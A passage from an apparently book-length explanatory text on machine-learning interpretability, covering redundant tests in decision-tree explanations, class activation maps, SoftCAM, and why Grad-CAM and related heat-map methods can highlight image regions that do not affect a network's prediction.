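Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications. In each tree, between 11 and 80 per cent of the paths are redundant, meaning they contain at least one redundant test. The trees are not a random sample, so they don't establish a typical rate, but they show that experts had published trees with redundant paths as models of clarity for decades.

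The better evidence on frequency comes from trees that the researchers trained on public datasets. They used two learning programs, ITI and a commercial product called Interpretable AI, and limited the latter's trees to six levels. On average, 32 per cent of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees were redundant, compared with 47 per cent in ITI's. The redundant paths covered about 20 per cent of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and about 38 per cent for ITI.

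In one very deep tree for thyroid disease, a path had 40 tests, although five or six features were enough for the prediction. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a deep tree may test the same feature repeatedly on one path.

Optimal trees did no better, with redundant tests in 55 to 75 per cent of the paths in four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT. Four trees are too few for a reliable average, and these had only five to nine paths each. But the result makes sense, because the algorithms penalise leaves, and a redundant test may allow a tree to have fewer of them. In the bank's tree, the income test is redundant for the applicant with small debts, but the tree needs it for everyone else.

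Some functions make redundant tests unavoidable in every tree that computes them. Take a function of m yes-or-no features that is 1 when at least one feature is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a 1 determines the output, and a 0 leaves the same problem with m − 1 features. The tree therefore has a path with m − 1 zeros followed by a single 1. That 1 is sufficient by itself, so all the other tests on the path are redundant. This holds for any order of the tests, and therefore for the smallest tree too. With 20 features, some input must go through 20 tests even though one feature value guarantees its output.

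Other functions need no redundant tests. A tree for the machine that fails when exactly one of its two valves is open has four paths, and each needs both of its tests. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree is free of redundancy only when the conditions on every path already form a sufficient explanation, which they consider extremely unlikely in practice. But in their own results, the Interpretable AI tree for handwritten digits had 61 paths and no redundancy, and the one for letters had almost none. This is likely because there are ten digits or 26 letters to tell apart, so the branch not taken will rarely lead to the same answer.

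### What the model did and what settles the verdict

From these results, Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable, "as long as interpretability of decision trees equates with succinctness of explanations". Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. A path with five tests easily meets Lipton's strict standard of transparency, even if three of them are redundant. A path with 40 tests may well fail because it is too long to follow easily, whether or not every test is necessary.

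The main reply is that a path records what the model did, whereas a sufficient explanation states which facts would have guaranteed the verdict whatever the rest of the application contained. Here, the model tested the applicant's income, which was too low for immediate approval, and then tested the debts. The path is still a faithful record if one of those tests was redundant, because both took place.

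Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that if two trees give the same prediction for every possible input, they have exactly the same sufficient explanations, even if their paths differ. For example, the bank could test debts before income and still approve the same people. This would change the paths but not the sufficient explanations, so nobody could use those explanations to tell which tree the bank had used. Sufficient explanations depend only on the function from inputs to predictions, so a neural network that computed the same function would share them too.

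Some uses, such as auditing for discrimination, require the full path. Suppose a bank's tree first tests citizenship and approves all citizens without further tests, while everyone else must have small debts. If a non-citizen with small debts gets a loan, the sufficient explanation is "small debts". It leaves out citizenship, so an auditor who saw only that explanation would miss that the bank put this applicant through a test that citizens never face.

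But people who want to know why they received a verdict usually want reasons, and they can easily misread a path as a list of them. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. *No silver bullet* adds that people will mostly be unable to find a reason shorter than the path without a computer's help. This may be too pessimistic for small trees, since Piltaver and colleagues' respondents could usually work out what must change for an animal to reach another class. That is a similar skill, though the respondents were looking for a route to a given class, not a minimal reason.

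Researchers who build trees have since taken up the criticism. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), McTavish, Boner, Rudin and colleagues accept that trees can mislead, because each one combines a classifier with one particular order of evaluating it. They remove the order by rewriting the whole tree as a minimal logical formula, a list of alternatives in which no condition is redundant. For the noughts-and-crosses tree, such a formula predicts a win if X holds the centre or two corners on the same side of the board. This rule is hard to see in the tree's eight leaves.

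The order of the tests also causes practical problems. If the applicant's income is missing, a clerk following the bank's tree cannot get past the root, even when debts of 5,000 make approval certain. McTavish and colleagues randomly removed half the values from four datasets and used small CART trees to predict the outcomes. Their formulas gave a definite prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the paths did. When each feature had a price, as a medical test does, using the formulas to choose the order cost less on average than following the tree. This was true for all four datasets.

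The formulas also show how many trees in a Rashomon set are equivalent. For the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues found 12,785 near-optimal trees on average, which computed only 2,135 different functions. They used a wider margin and a smaller penalty for leaves than the SPLIT experiments did. Many of the alternatives open to a bank therefore only reorder the same decisions, but thousands of real alternatives remain.

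Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object to the method but not the aim. Computing a minimal formula can take exponential time. A standard program had not finished after 150,000 seconds on one of their specially constructed trees, which had 45 nodes. Dropping one test at a time took only 1.71 seconds to find a sufficient explanation for a similar tree with 1,203 nodes. McTavish and colleagues can answer that the trees people want to read are small, and that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves. The formula also covers the whole tree, while the faster procedure explains one prediction at a time.

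### Whether a computed reason is still built in

The path is a built-in explanation, but reducing it requires running a separate procedure on the finished tree, so strictly speaking the reduced path is no longer built in.

The reduced path is still very different from LIME's weights, which are estimates and may be wrong. The reduction procedure covers every possible input, only deletes conditions from the path, and gives a result that anyone who has the tree can check. The result is best described as an exact post hoc explanation made from conditions built into the model.

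Sufficient explanations that draw on the whole input are further from the computation, because they can include features the tree never tested. On the board where X holds all four corners, the path tests the centre, the top left and the bottom left. The two right-hand corners are a sufficient explanation of the verdict, but the tree tested neither, so it would be false to say that it used them to reach its prediction. Izza and colleagues avoid this by keeping only explanations made from conditions on the path.

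An input follows only one path through a decision tree, but it may have many sufficient explanations. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 5,000, either the income alone or the debts alone would be a correct explanation. A bank that computes sufficient explanations can give the one it prefers. If it reports the path instead, it has no such choice once it has chosen the tree.

*No silver bullet* still defends the use of trees, arguing that computers can explain them exactly and quickly. Researchers are extending the same approach to larger models. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses one logical framework to produce several types of explanation for single trees and for ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. The argument that computers can explain trees doesn't depend on a clerk being able to read the reason directly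 from them, so it applies even to the tree with 1,203 nodes, which no clerk could take in. But it requires the applicant to trust a second program or have someone check its answer against the tree.

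## Class activation maps and the score they add up to

Decision trees are unsuitable for photographs because they test single pixels. Convolutional networks instead apply the same small test at every position in the image. Many end in steps simple enough that a person can divide the class score exactly among the regions of the image. The result is the class activation map, which NIST lists as post hoc.

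### From a photograph to a class score

The small test is a filter, a grid of perhaps three by three weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It usually replaces a negative total with zero, then moves the filter along and repeats. The totals form a new grid, the filter's feature map, in which a large number means the patch at that position resembles the filter's pattern.

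Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to the pixels, so it can respond to combinations such as an edge beside a patch of red. The network also shrinks the maps between some layers, a step called pooling, for example by keeping only the largest number in each block of four cells. ResNet-50, a widely used network, ends with 2,048 feature maps, each only 16 by 16 cells for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

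The network still has to turn these grids into one score per class. Older designs fed every cell into further layers of weighted sums. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) compared these layers to a black box between the feature maps and the classes, and replaced them with global average pooling, which takes the average of the cells in each feature map. The network had one final feature map per class, so each average was the score for that class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its error rate was 10.41 per cent, compared with 10.88 per cent for the best version with an ordinary final layer.

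ResNet and similar networks keep the averaging but put a linear layer after it. For each class, this layer multiplies every average by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant.

### Weighting first and averaging afterwards

The class activation map comes from swapping those last two steps, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) did in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. For one class, let fₖ be the k-th feature map, wₖ the weight that the class gives it, b the constant, and avg the average over all cells. The class score is:

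S = Σₖ wₖ × avg(fₖ) + b

A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum, so the same score is also:

S = avg(M) + b, where M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

M is the class activation map. It has one number for each cell (x, y), and the average of these numbers plus the constant b is the class score. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which only changes the scale, and set b to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

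Suppose a network that classifies birds ends with two 2×2 feature maps. For the class "robin", the maps have weights 1 and −0.5, and the constant is zero.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class activation map for "robin" | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Averaging first gives 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Weighting first gives the map in the last row, whose average is also (4 + 0 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The map also shows that the top left of the picture raised the score for "robin" and the bottom half lowered it. To display the map, a program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it in.

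### Locating objects without boxes

Zhou and colleagues used the maps to find objects in photographs. Networks normally learn this from pictures with a box drawn around each object, but theirs had learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs labelled only with a class. They rebuilt three well-known networks to end in global average pooling and one linear layer, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. To turn a map into a box, they kept the regions with values above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

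The benchmark allowed five guesses per photograph, each a class and a box, and counted an error if none was right. The best of the rebuilt networks, based on GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 42.9 per cent. A hand-made rule for choosing between tight and loose boxes lowered this to 37.1 per cent. The rate for an earlier technique, which traced the score back to individual pixels, was 46.4 per cent.

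When GoogLeNet was trained with boxes, its error rate was 26.7 per cent, about ten points lower than the 37.1 per cent without them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged this gap. The paper's abstract compares the 37.1 per cent with 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, an older and weaker network trained with boxes.

They also found that averaging each feature map located objects better than taking its maximum, with an error rate of 43.0 per cent on the validation photographs, compared with 45.3 per cent for the maximum. A maximum depends on one cell, so responding to the rest of the object does not raise it, whereas an average rises with every part the network recognises.

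Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, still ranked class activation mapping among the best ways to locate objects without bounding boxes, but noted that locating an object and explaining a classification are different tasks. If a network recognises a breed of dog from the head alone, a map that highlights only the head is a correct explanation but produces a poor bounding box. Zhou and colleagues' error rates are therefore weak evidence about how well the maps explain classifications.

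### Only the difference between two maps affects the prediction

A class score doesn't decide anything until the network compares it with the others. The softmax function makes this comparison by turning the scores into probabilities:

p(A) = exp(S(A)) / Σ exp(S(c)), summed over all classes c

Adding the same number d to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(d), so the probabilities stay the same. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that increasing every class's weight for one feature map by the same amount adds the same pattern to every class activation map and raises every class score equally, but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

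In the bird example, let a second class, "sparrow", have the weights 0.25 and 0. Then add 1 to both classes' weights for feature map 2:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, original weights | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Sparrow, original weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Robin, changed weights | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sparrow, changed weights | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
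| Robin minus sparrow, either way | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |

Both versions give "robin" a probability of about 56 per cent, and they would agree on every other photograph too. But the bottom half of the picture counts against "robin" in the original map and for it in the changed one. Training doesn't settle which map is right, because the usual measure of error depends only on the probabilities. Explanations based on gradients, which measure how the class score reacts to tiny changes in each pixel, have the same problem. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* showed in 2020 that adding the same function to every class score can change these explanations arbitrarily without changing the probabilities.

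Kim and colleagues object that two mathematically identical functions should have the same explanation. The bank's two equivalent trees show that this objection is too strong. The more serious problem is that the part of a map common to all classes doesn't affect the prediction. An explanation that mixes this part with the part that does can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the common part. The difference also has an exact meaning, because its average, plus the difference between the two constants, is the logarithm of the odds between the classes:

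log(p(A) / p(B)) = avg(M(A) − M(B)) + b(A) − b(B)

The class activation map for "robin" explains the network's score for "robin". Subtracting the "sparrow" map from it gives a difference map, which explains why the network scored "robin" higher than "sparrow". With a thousand classes, each prediction has 999 such comparisons, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.

### What the displayed picture loses

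Most programs change the map before showing it. According to Kim and colleagues, the standard display replaces negative values with zero and divides the rest by the maximum, to put everything between 0 and 1. The robin map (4, 0, −1, −1) then becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The top right, which had no effect on the score, now looks the same as the bottom half, which lowered it. The display also hides the strength of the evidence, because a map whose highest value was 0.04 would look as bright as this one, whose highest value was 4.

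Subtracting such pictures doesn't recover the difference between the classes. The sparrow map (1, 0, 0, 0) also becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), so the difference between the two displays is blank, even though the network scored "robin" higher. Another common display rescales each map using its minimum and maximum instead of cutting off the negative values. This removes a constant added to every cell, but not a pattern that varies across the image.

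Kim and colleagues tested difference maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, such as the head and the wing. A good difference map should highlight those parts. On a precision score out of 100, class activation maps averaged 29.6, and four methods based on gradients scored between 13.9 and 21.4. But they rescaled the maps to between 0 and 1 before subtracting them, so the test may undervalue the exact difference. The test also assumes that the network distinguishes the species by the parts people listed.

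Their own model, CALM, scored 34.3. It computes a probability for each combination of class and location, then adds these up over all locations to get the probability of the class, so the numbers in its map can be read as probabilities. This design lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5 to 70.4 per cent but raised it slightly on the bird images.

Oh and Noh instead copied the final layer and trained the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, which removes the freedom to shift all the scores together. With ResNet-50, the share of ImageNet photographs in which the top guess had both the right class and a good box rose from 47.7 to 49.4 per cent. But the map comes from the copy while the original layer still makes the prediction, so the improved map explains a second classifier, much as LIME's weights describe a second model.

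### Where the evidence lies, but not what it is

Even an exact difference map only shows how much each location contributes to the score. In ResNet-50, the value in each cell is a sum of 2,048 products, one per feature map, and the class activation map keeps only the total. The 4 in the top left of the robin map might come from a red breast, the shape of a beak, or a kind of twig that often appears in photographs of robins. A low total might mean that there was no evidence in that cell, or that strong evidence for and against the class cancelled out.

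Someone could list the 2,048 products for a cell, but they would still need to work out what each filter responds to, because filters aren't labeled. The map also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed their numbers. And a cell doesn't strictly correspond to one spot in the photograph, because the earlier layers combine information from a larger area around that spot.

The coarse grid also limits the maps. In a 16 by 16 grid, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which may be larger than an early sign of disease. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) considers the maps useful for quickly checking whether a model's focus matches the structures in a tissue sample, but warns that they may miss small or subtle structures.

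### SoftCAM and the penalty on dense maps

Berens and Kerol Djoumessi of the University of Tübingen released SoftCAM in 2025. It makes the class activation map an explicit step in the network. The conference version, *SoftCAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026), says this makes standard networks "inherently interpretable".

The design replaces the global average pooling and the linear layer after it with one filter per class, each covering a single cell. At every cell, the filter multiplies each feature map's value by the class's weight for that map and adds up the products, which gives one evidence map per class. The network averages each evidence map to get the class score, then applies softmax. Lin and colleagues' 2013 network had already averaged one map per class.

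SoftCAM's main addition is a penalty on the maps during training. The algorithm minimises:

prediction error + λ₁ × Σ|A| + λ₂ × ΣA²

Here A stands for the values in the evidence maps, and the sums run over every cell and every class. The λ₁ term, the lasso penalty, pushes many values to exactly zero, leaving only a few small regions in the map. The λ₂ term, the ridge penalty, keeps values small without setting them to zero, which suits diseases that cover a large area.

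The penalty also discourages adding a common pattern to every map, a benefit that the paper doesn't discuss. In the top-left cell of the bird example, the values 4 and 1 add 5 to the lasso sum. The values 3 and 0 have the same difference but add only 3. The penalty therefore favours maps with less in common, although with two classes, several pairs with the same difference, such as 2 and −1, also add only 3.

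Djoumessi and Berens tested SoftCAM on three collections of medical images:

- *Retinal photographs.* The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in 45,923 images. Clinicians had marked the damage in 65 of them.
- *Retinal scans.* The task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. Clinicians had marked 40 scans.
- *Chest X-rays.* The task was to detect pneumonia in 14,863 images, with boxes around the affected areas.

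The SoftCAM paper modified two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Without a penalty, SoftCAM was at least as accurate as the ordinary network in five of the six comparisons. The exception was ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, where accuracy fell from 95.3 per cent to 94.2 per cent without a penalty and to 94.1 per cent with the lasso penalty. The first drop means about 25 more mistakes on a test set of roughly 2,230 X-rays.

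To test the maps, they divided each image into patches of 33 by 33 pixels and ranked them by their value in the map. The localisation test measured how many of the top 15 patches overlapped the marked areas. The faithfulness test covered the top patches one after another and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its prediction fell. The results for ResNet-50 include Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM uses gradients as weights, and *Grad-CAM* (2016) proves that it reproduces the class activation map for this kind of network up to a constant factor. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels.

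| Method | Overlap: photographs | Overlap: scans | Overlap: X-rays | Deletion: photographs | Deletion: scans | Deletion: X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SoftCAM, lasso penalty | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

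Higher is better for overlap, and lower is better for deletion. The lasso version had the best overlap on all three collections, and on the retinal scans it was far ahead in both tests. On the retinal photographs, the two SoftCAM versions had the worst deletion scores of all seven methods tested, even though their overlap was the best. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the network may use signals that clinicians don't see. If so, a map can accurately show what the network uses and still miss the marked damage.

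The deletion scores are hard to compare because SoftCAM's maps explain the SoftCAM network, while the other methods explain the ordinary one. If confidence falls faster in the SoftCAM network, SoftCAM's maps may be better, or the network may be more sensitive to covered patches.

### Built in or post hoc

For ResNet-50, Djoumessi and Berens' equations use the same formula for SoftCAM's maps and ordinary class activation maps, multiplying each feature map by the class's weight and adding up the results. Without a penalty, the two networks differ only in whether they average before or after that step, so with the same weights they produce the same maps and class scores. The equations therefore don't support the sharp contrast Djoumessi and Berens draw between the two kinds of map.

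Djoumessi and Berens later confirmed this in *TTE-CAM* (2026). They took trained ResNet-50 networks, copied the weights of the linear layer into the one-cell filters and did no further training. Accuracy on the chest X-rays stayed at 95.3 per cent, and they describe the new maps as "identical to CAM". So SoftCAM's loss of accuracy on the X-rays came from retraining the network, not from the rearrangement. *Explainable AI For COVID-19 CT Classifiers* had made the same replacement five years earlier and also called the two layers mathematically equivalent.

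Another measurement on the chest X-rays was the share of each map's positive evidence that fell inside the boxes. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.525 and SoftCAM without a penalty scored 0.526. On the retinal scans, the overlap scores were 0.15 for Grad-CAM and 0.46 for SoftCAM. The formulas are the same, but the networks were trained separately. Training can leave a different common pattern in the maps, which may account for part of the gap.

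SoftCAM makes two real changes. The first is the penalty, which in its lasso form raised the X-ray score from 0.526 to 0.654. The second is rebuilding the final layers of networks such as VGG-16, which have several final layers with nonlinear steps between them. Averaging before a nonlinear step gives a different result from averaging after it, so VGG-16 has no exact class activation map until its final layers are rebuilt. TTE-CAM's copying of weights doesn't work for VGG-16 for the related reason that its layer sizes don't match.

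Recent papers still disagree about whether to call class activation mapping post hoc. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) treats it as post hoc. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026), Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that every network with average pooling and a linear final layer already fits the usual definition of a self-explainable model. In their proof, the list of weights for a class acts as a prototype, and each cell of the map measures how well that part of the image matches the prototype.

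For a network of this kind, the raw map is best counted as built in. It uses the network's own feature maps and weights, and it lists the terms of a sum that the network computes, grouped by location instead of by feature map. The total is the same either way. Shortening a decision-tree path is different because it requires a search through inputs other than the one being explained. The clipped and rescaled picture is post hoc, even when the map comes from SoftCAM.

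The map can be built into the model and still be a poor explanation, as Boubekki and Clemmensen's own measurements show. They measured how closely each class's weights align with the network's internal representations of images from that class, where 1 means the directions match exactly. The weights averaged about 0.5, while prototypes computed directly from the images scored between 0.79 and 0.93. The weights separate a class from the others but don't resemble its typical member, so they are a poor guide to how the network represents a typical robin, for example.

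### The four questions applied to class activation maps

The raw class activation map is either part of the model's computation or an exact regrouping of it. It accounts for the whole class score apart from the constant, but it doesn't explain how the network produced the last feature maps. The prediction also depends on the differences between the maps for different classes. A class activation map starts from 2,048 grids of numbers that nobody has explained, whereas the bank's two comparisons start from the applicant's income and debts.

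The map is labeled only with the name of the class, and readers can easily infer too much from that label. A bright region on the map for "pneumonia" raised the score for pneumonia, but the lung may not be diseased there.

The map gives exact predictions for changes inside the network. Setting the top-left cell of the robin map to zero lowers the robin score by 4/4, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the prediction switches to "sparrow" if the sparrow map is unchanged. The map cannot predict the new score when the top left of the photograph is covered, because the earlier layers then compute new feature maps and several cells may change at once.

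## When a heat map points to the wrong part of the image

The class activation map for "robin" is exact over the cells of the network's last feature maps. The program that overlays it on the photograph assumes that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. In deep networks this is often untrue, so even the original map can highlight the wrong part of the image. Networks that don't end in average pooling and one linear layer need a different formula, and the most popular one can highlight areas that have no effect on the prediction.

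### How far one cell reaches

The receptive field of a cell is the area of the image that can affect its value. In the first layer, a 3-by-3 filter gives each cell a field of 3 by 3 pixels. A cell in the second layer combines 3 by 3 of those cells, so its field is 5 by 5 pixels, and in the third layer it is 7 by 7. After a pooling step halves the grid's width and height, neighbouring cells are two pixels apart, and each further layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two. After dozens of layers and several pooling steps, the field can cover most of the image.

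Some pixels in a receptive field matter more than others. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, measured how much small changes in each pixel alter the last feature map of VGG-16, averaged over many images. The influence followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. With that curve, only about 4 per cent of the influence on a cell comes from the pixels in its own square.

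Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge a map, colours each pixel with a blend of at most four of the nearest cells, even though the pixel may have affected many others. Kim, Koo and colleagues instead spread each cell's value over the picture in the shape of the measured bell curve. When they then covered the less highlighted half of each image, the network's confidence fell by 40 per cent on average, compared with 48 per cent for Grad-CAM. They had also changed the formula for the map, however, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new enlargement alone.

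Using a single bell curve also means assuming that every cell depends on the area around its own position. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this in *FAME*, one cell at a time. They picked a cell in a 7 by 7 grid and altered the photograph in up to 500 tiny steps, each chosen to push that cell's values towards zero. The pixels that changed most are those that influence the cell most.

In a photograph of a bear, some cells in ResNet-101's grid depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and the background. Zhang and Günther then compared face recognition networks of different depths. In the 34-layer network, each cell depended mainly on nearby pixels. In the 50- and 101-layer networks, the areas were larger and had shifted, so that cells at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. A heat map could therefore show a bright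 patch over the forehead that was caused by pixels at the nose.

Zhang and Günther present these results as pictures and don't measure how far the areas spread or move, so it is hard to say how large the error typically is. Their pictures do show that the assumption can fail badly. They conclude that methods based on class activation maps are unreliable for deep networks. They have shown that the enlarged picture is unreliable, but their conclusion is too strong for the raw map, because its cells still add up to the class score.

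They also use the same procedure to explain predictions, by finding the pixels that most affect a class score. On ImageNet, removing the 10 per cent of pixels that FAME ranked highest hurt the networks' performance more than removing Grad-CAM's top 10 per cent (0.43 against 0.27 on their measure). When they removed half the pixels, Grad-CAM did slightly better (2.26 against 2.17). FAME's maps also lack the main advantage of the class activation map, since their values don't add up to the class score.

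### One averaged weight per feature map

Class activation mapping needs a network with a pooled, linear ending. Rebuilding VGG-16 in this way raised its classification error on ImageNet by about 3 percentage points, according to *Grad-CAM*, which offers a formula that works without rebuilding. It uses gradients. The gradient of the class score S with respect to one cell, ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y), states how fast the score changes when that cell's value in feature map k changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map to get one weight, then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

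αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y), summed over all cells

G(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y))

In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, raising one of the Z cells in feature map k by a small amount raises the map's average by 1/Z of that amount. The class score includes this average multiplied by a weight wₖ, so the score's gradient is wₖ/Z at every cell. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, which is also wₖ/Z, so its heat map is the class activation map divided by Z, with negative values removed. Rescaling the heat map for display cancels the division.

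Averaging is harmless here only because every cell has the same gradient. Many networks instead feed each cell into the next layer separately, with its own weight. The same pattern may then count for a class at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom. Here is an invented example with one feature map and a single linear layer:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
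|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Weight for the class | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | |
| Contribution to the score | 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The brightest cell in the Grad-CAM heat map is the bottom left, which contributes nothing to the score. The bottom-right cell lowers the score, but the heat map shows it as evidence for the class. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it can brighten, dim or reverse a whole map but cannot weight its cells separately.

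### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this error is easy to detect. They started from VGG-16, removed its last pooling step and trained it on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows of cells, which feed into three ordinary layers of weighted sums. In the first of these layers, they permanently set all the weights for the bottom nine rows to zero, so only the top five rows could affect the prediction.

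Those five rows have large receptive fields, so the network could still use most of the photograph. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the image and found that only the lowest 54 of its 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of its area, could not affect the prediction. The network named the right class for 66.5 per cent of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the restriction. The right class was among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent. They say the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

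They then made two sets of 100 test images, with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. Each image shows an animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part:

- *STACK-MIX* joins the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another.
- *STACK-GEN* consists of pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3, made from requests for one animal stacked on top of another and then cropped to fit.

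Any heat on the lower animal is a mistake. To measure it, Taimeskhanov and colleagues squared the brightness of every pixel, divided the total for the unusable area by the total for the whole map, and took the square root. The result is not simply the share of the heat. A map with the same brightness everywhere would score 49 per cent, and a perfect one would score 0. They tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods, most of which also give each feature map a single weight but choose it differently:

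| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM put heat on pixels that could not have affected the prediction, and Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniformly coloured picture would. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM made the same error without using gradients, so gradients are not the cause. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that for a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters and the lower half of its grid cut off, Grad-CAM's expected heat in that half is positive wherever the picture isn't blank.

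The experiment does not refute the original class activation map on the architecture it was designed for. The masked network has no such map, because it has no average pooling and has three final layers instead of one. In a pooled network, a class gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so nobody can cut off only the bottom rows this way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that their proof is relevant because a single final layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet averages its feature maps before that layer, which makes Grad-CAM's averaged weight correct.

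### Multiplying cell by cell

HiResCAM, the method that scored 0, leaves out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell's value by that cell's own gradient and then add up over the feature maps:

H(x, y) = Σₖ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y) × fₖ(x, y)

For the invented example, this gives 8, 2, 0 and −2, which are the true contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact for any network with a single linear layer after its last feature maps, whether or not the network pools them first. In such a network, the gradients are the layer's weights, and the map shows the products that the network adds to get the class score. With pooling, HiResCAM gives the same picture as the original map.

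The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several final layers. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a cell's value, and removing the value altogether may have quite a different effect when nonlinear steps follow. The proof therefore doesn't cover the masked network, which has three final layers. HiResCAM still got a perfect score of 0 there because changing a disconnected cell never changes the class score, so the gradient for that cell is zero.

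HiResCAM also made the opposite mistake on this network, leaving usable parts of the image blank. Its enlarged maps were blank over the lowest 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent was unusable. The top five rows of cells respond to pixels much further down the image, but enlargement puts their heat at the top. So HiResCAM corrects the weights but still assumes that a cell describes the pixels at its own position. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks "preserve spatial relationships". The blank area on the masked network and the shifted cells in *FAME* suggest that this is only roughly true.

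People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better. Yet only HiResCAM's maps were exact over the cells, because the network had one final layer. This is the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, and it can matter in medicine. On chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had predicted lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

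### Limiting each cell to a small patch

The surest way to know which pixels a cell depends on is to build the network so that each cell can depend only on a small patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this with BagNet, a version of ResNet-50. They replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which don't widen the receptive field. In the largest version, each cell depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The network computes a score for every class from each patch, then averages the scores across patches. The patch scores for each class form a class activation map.

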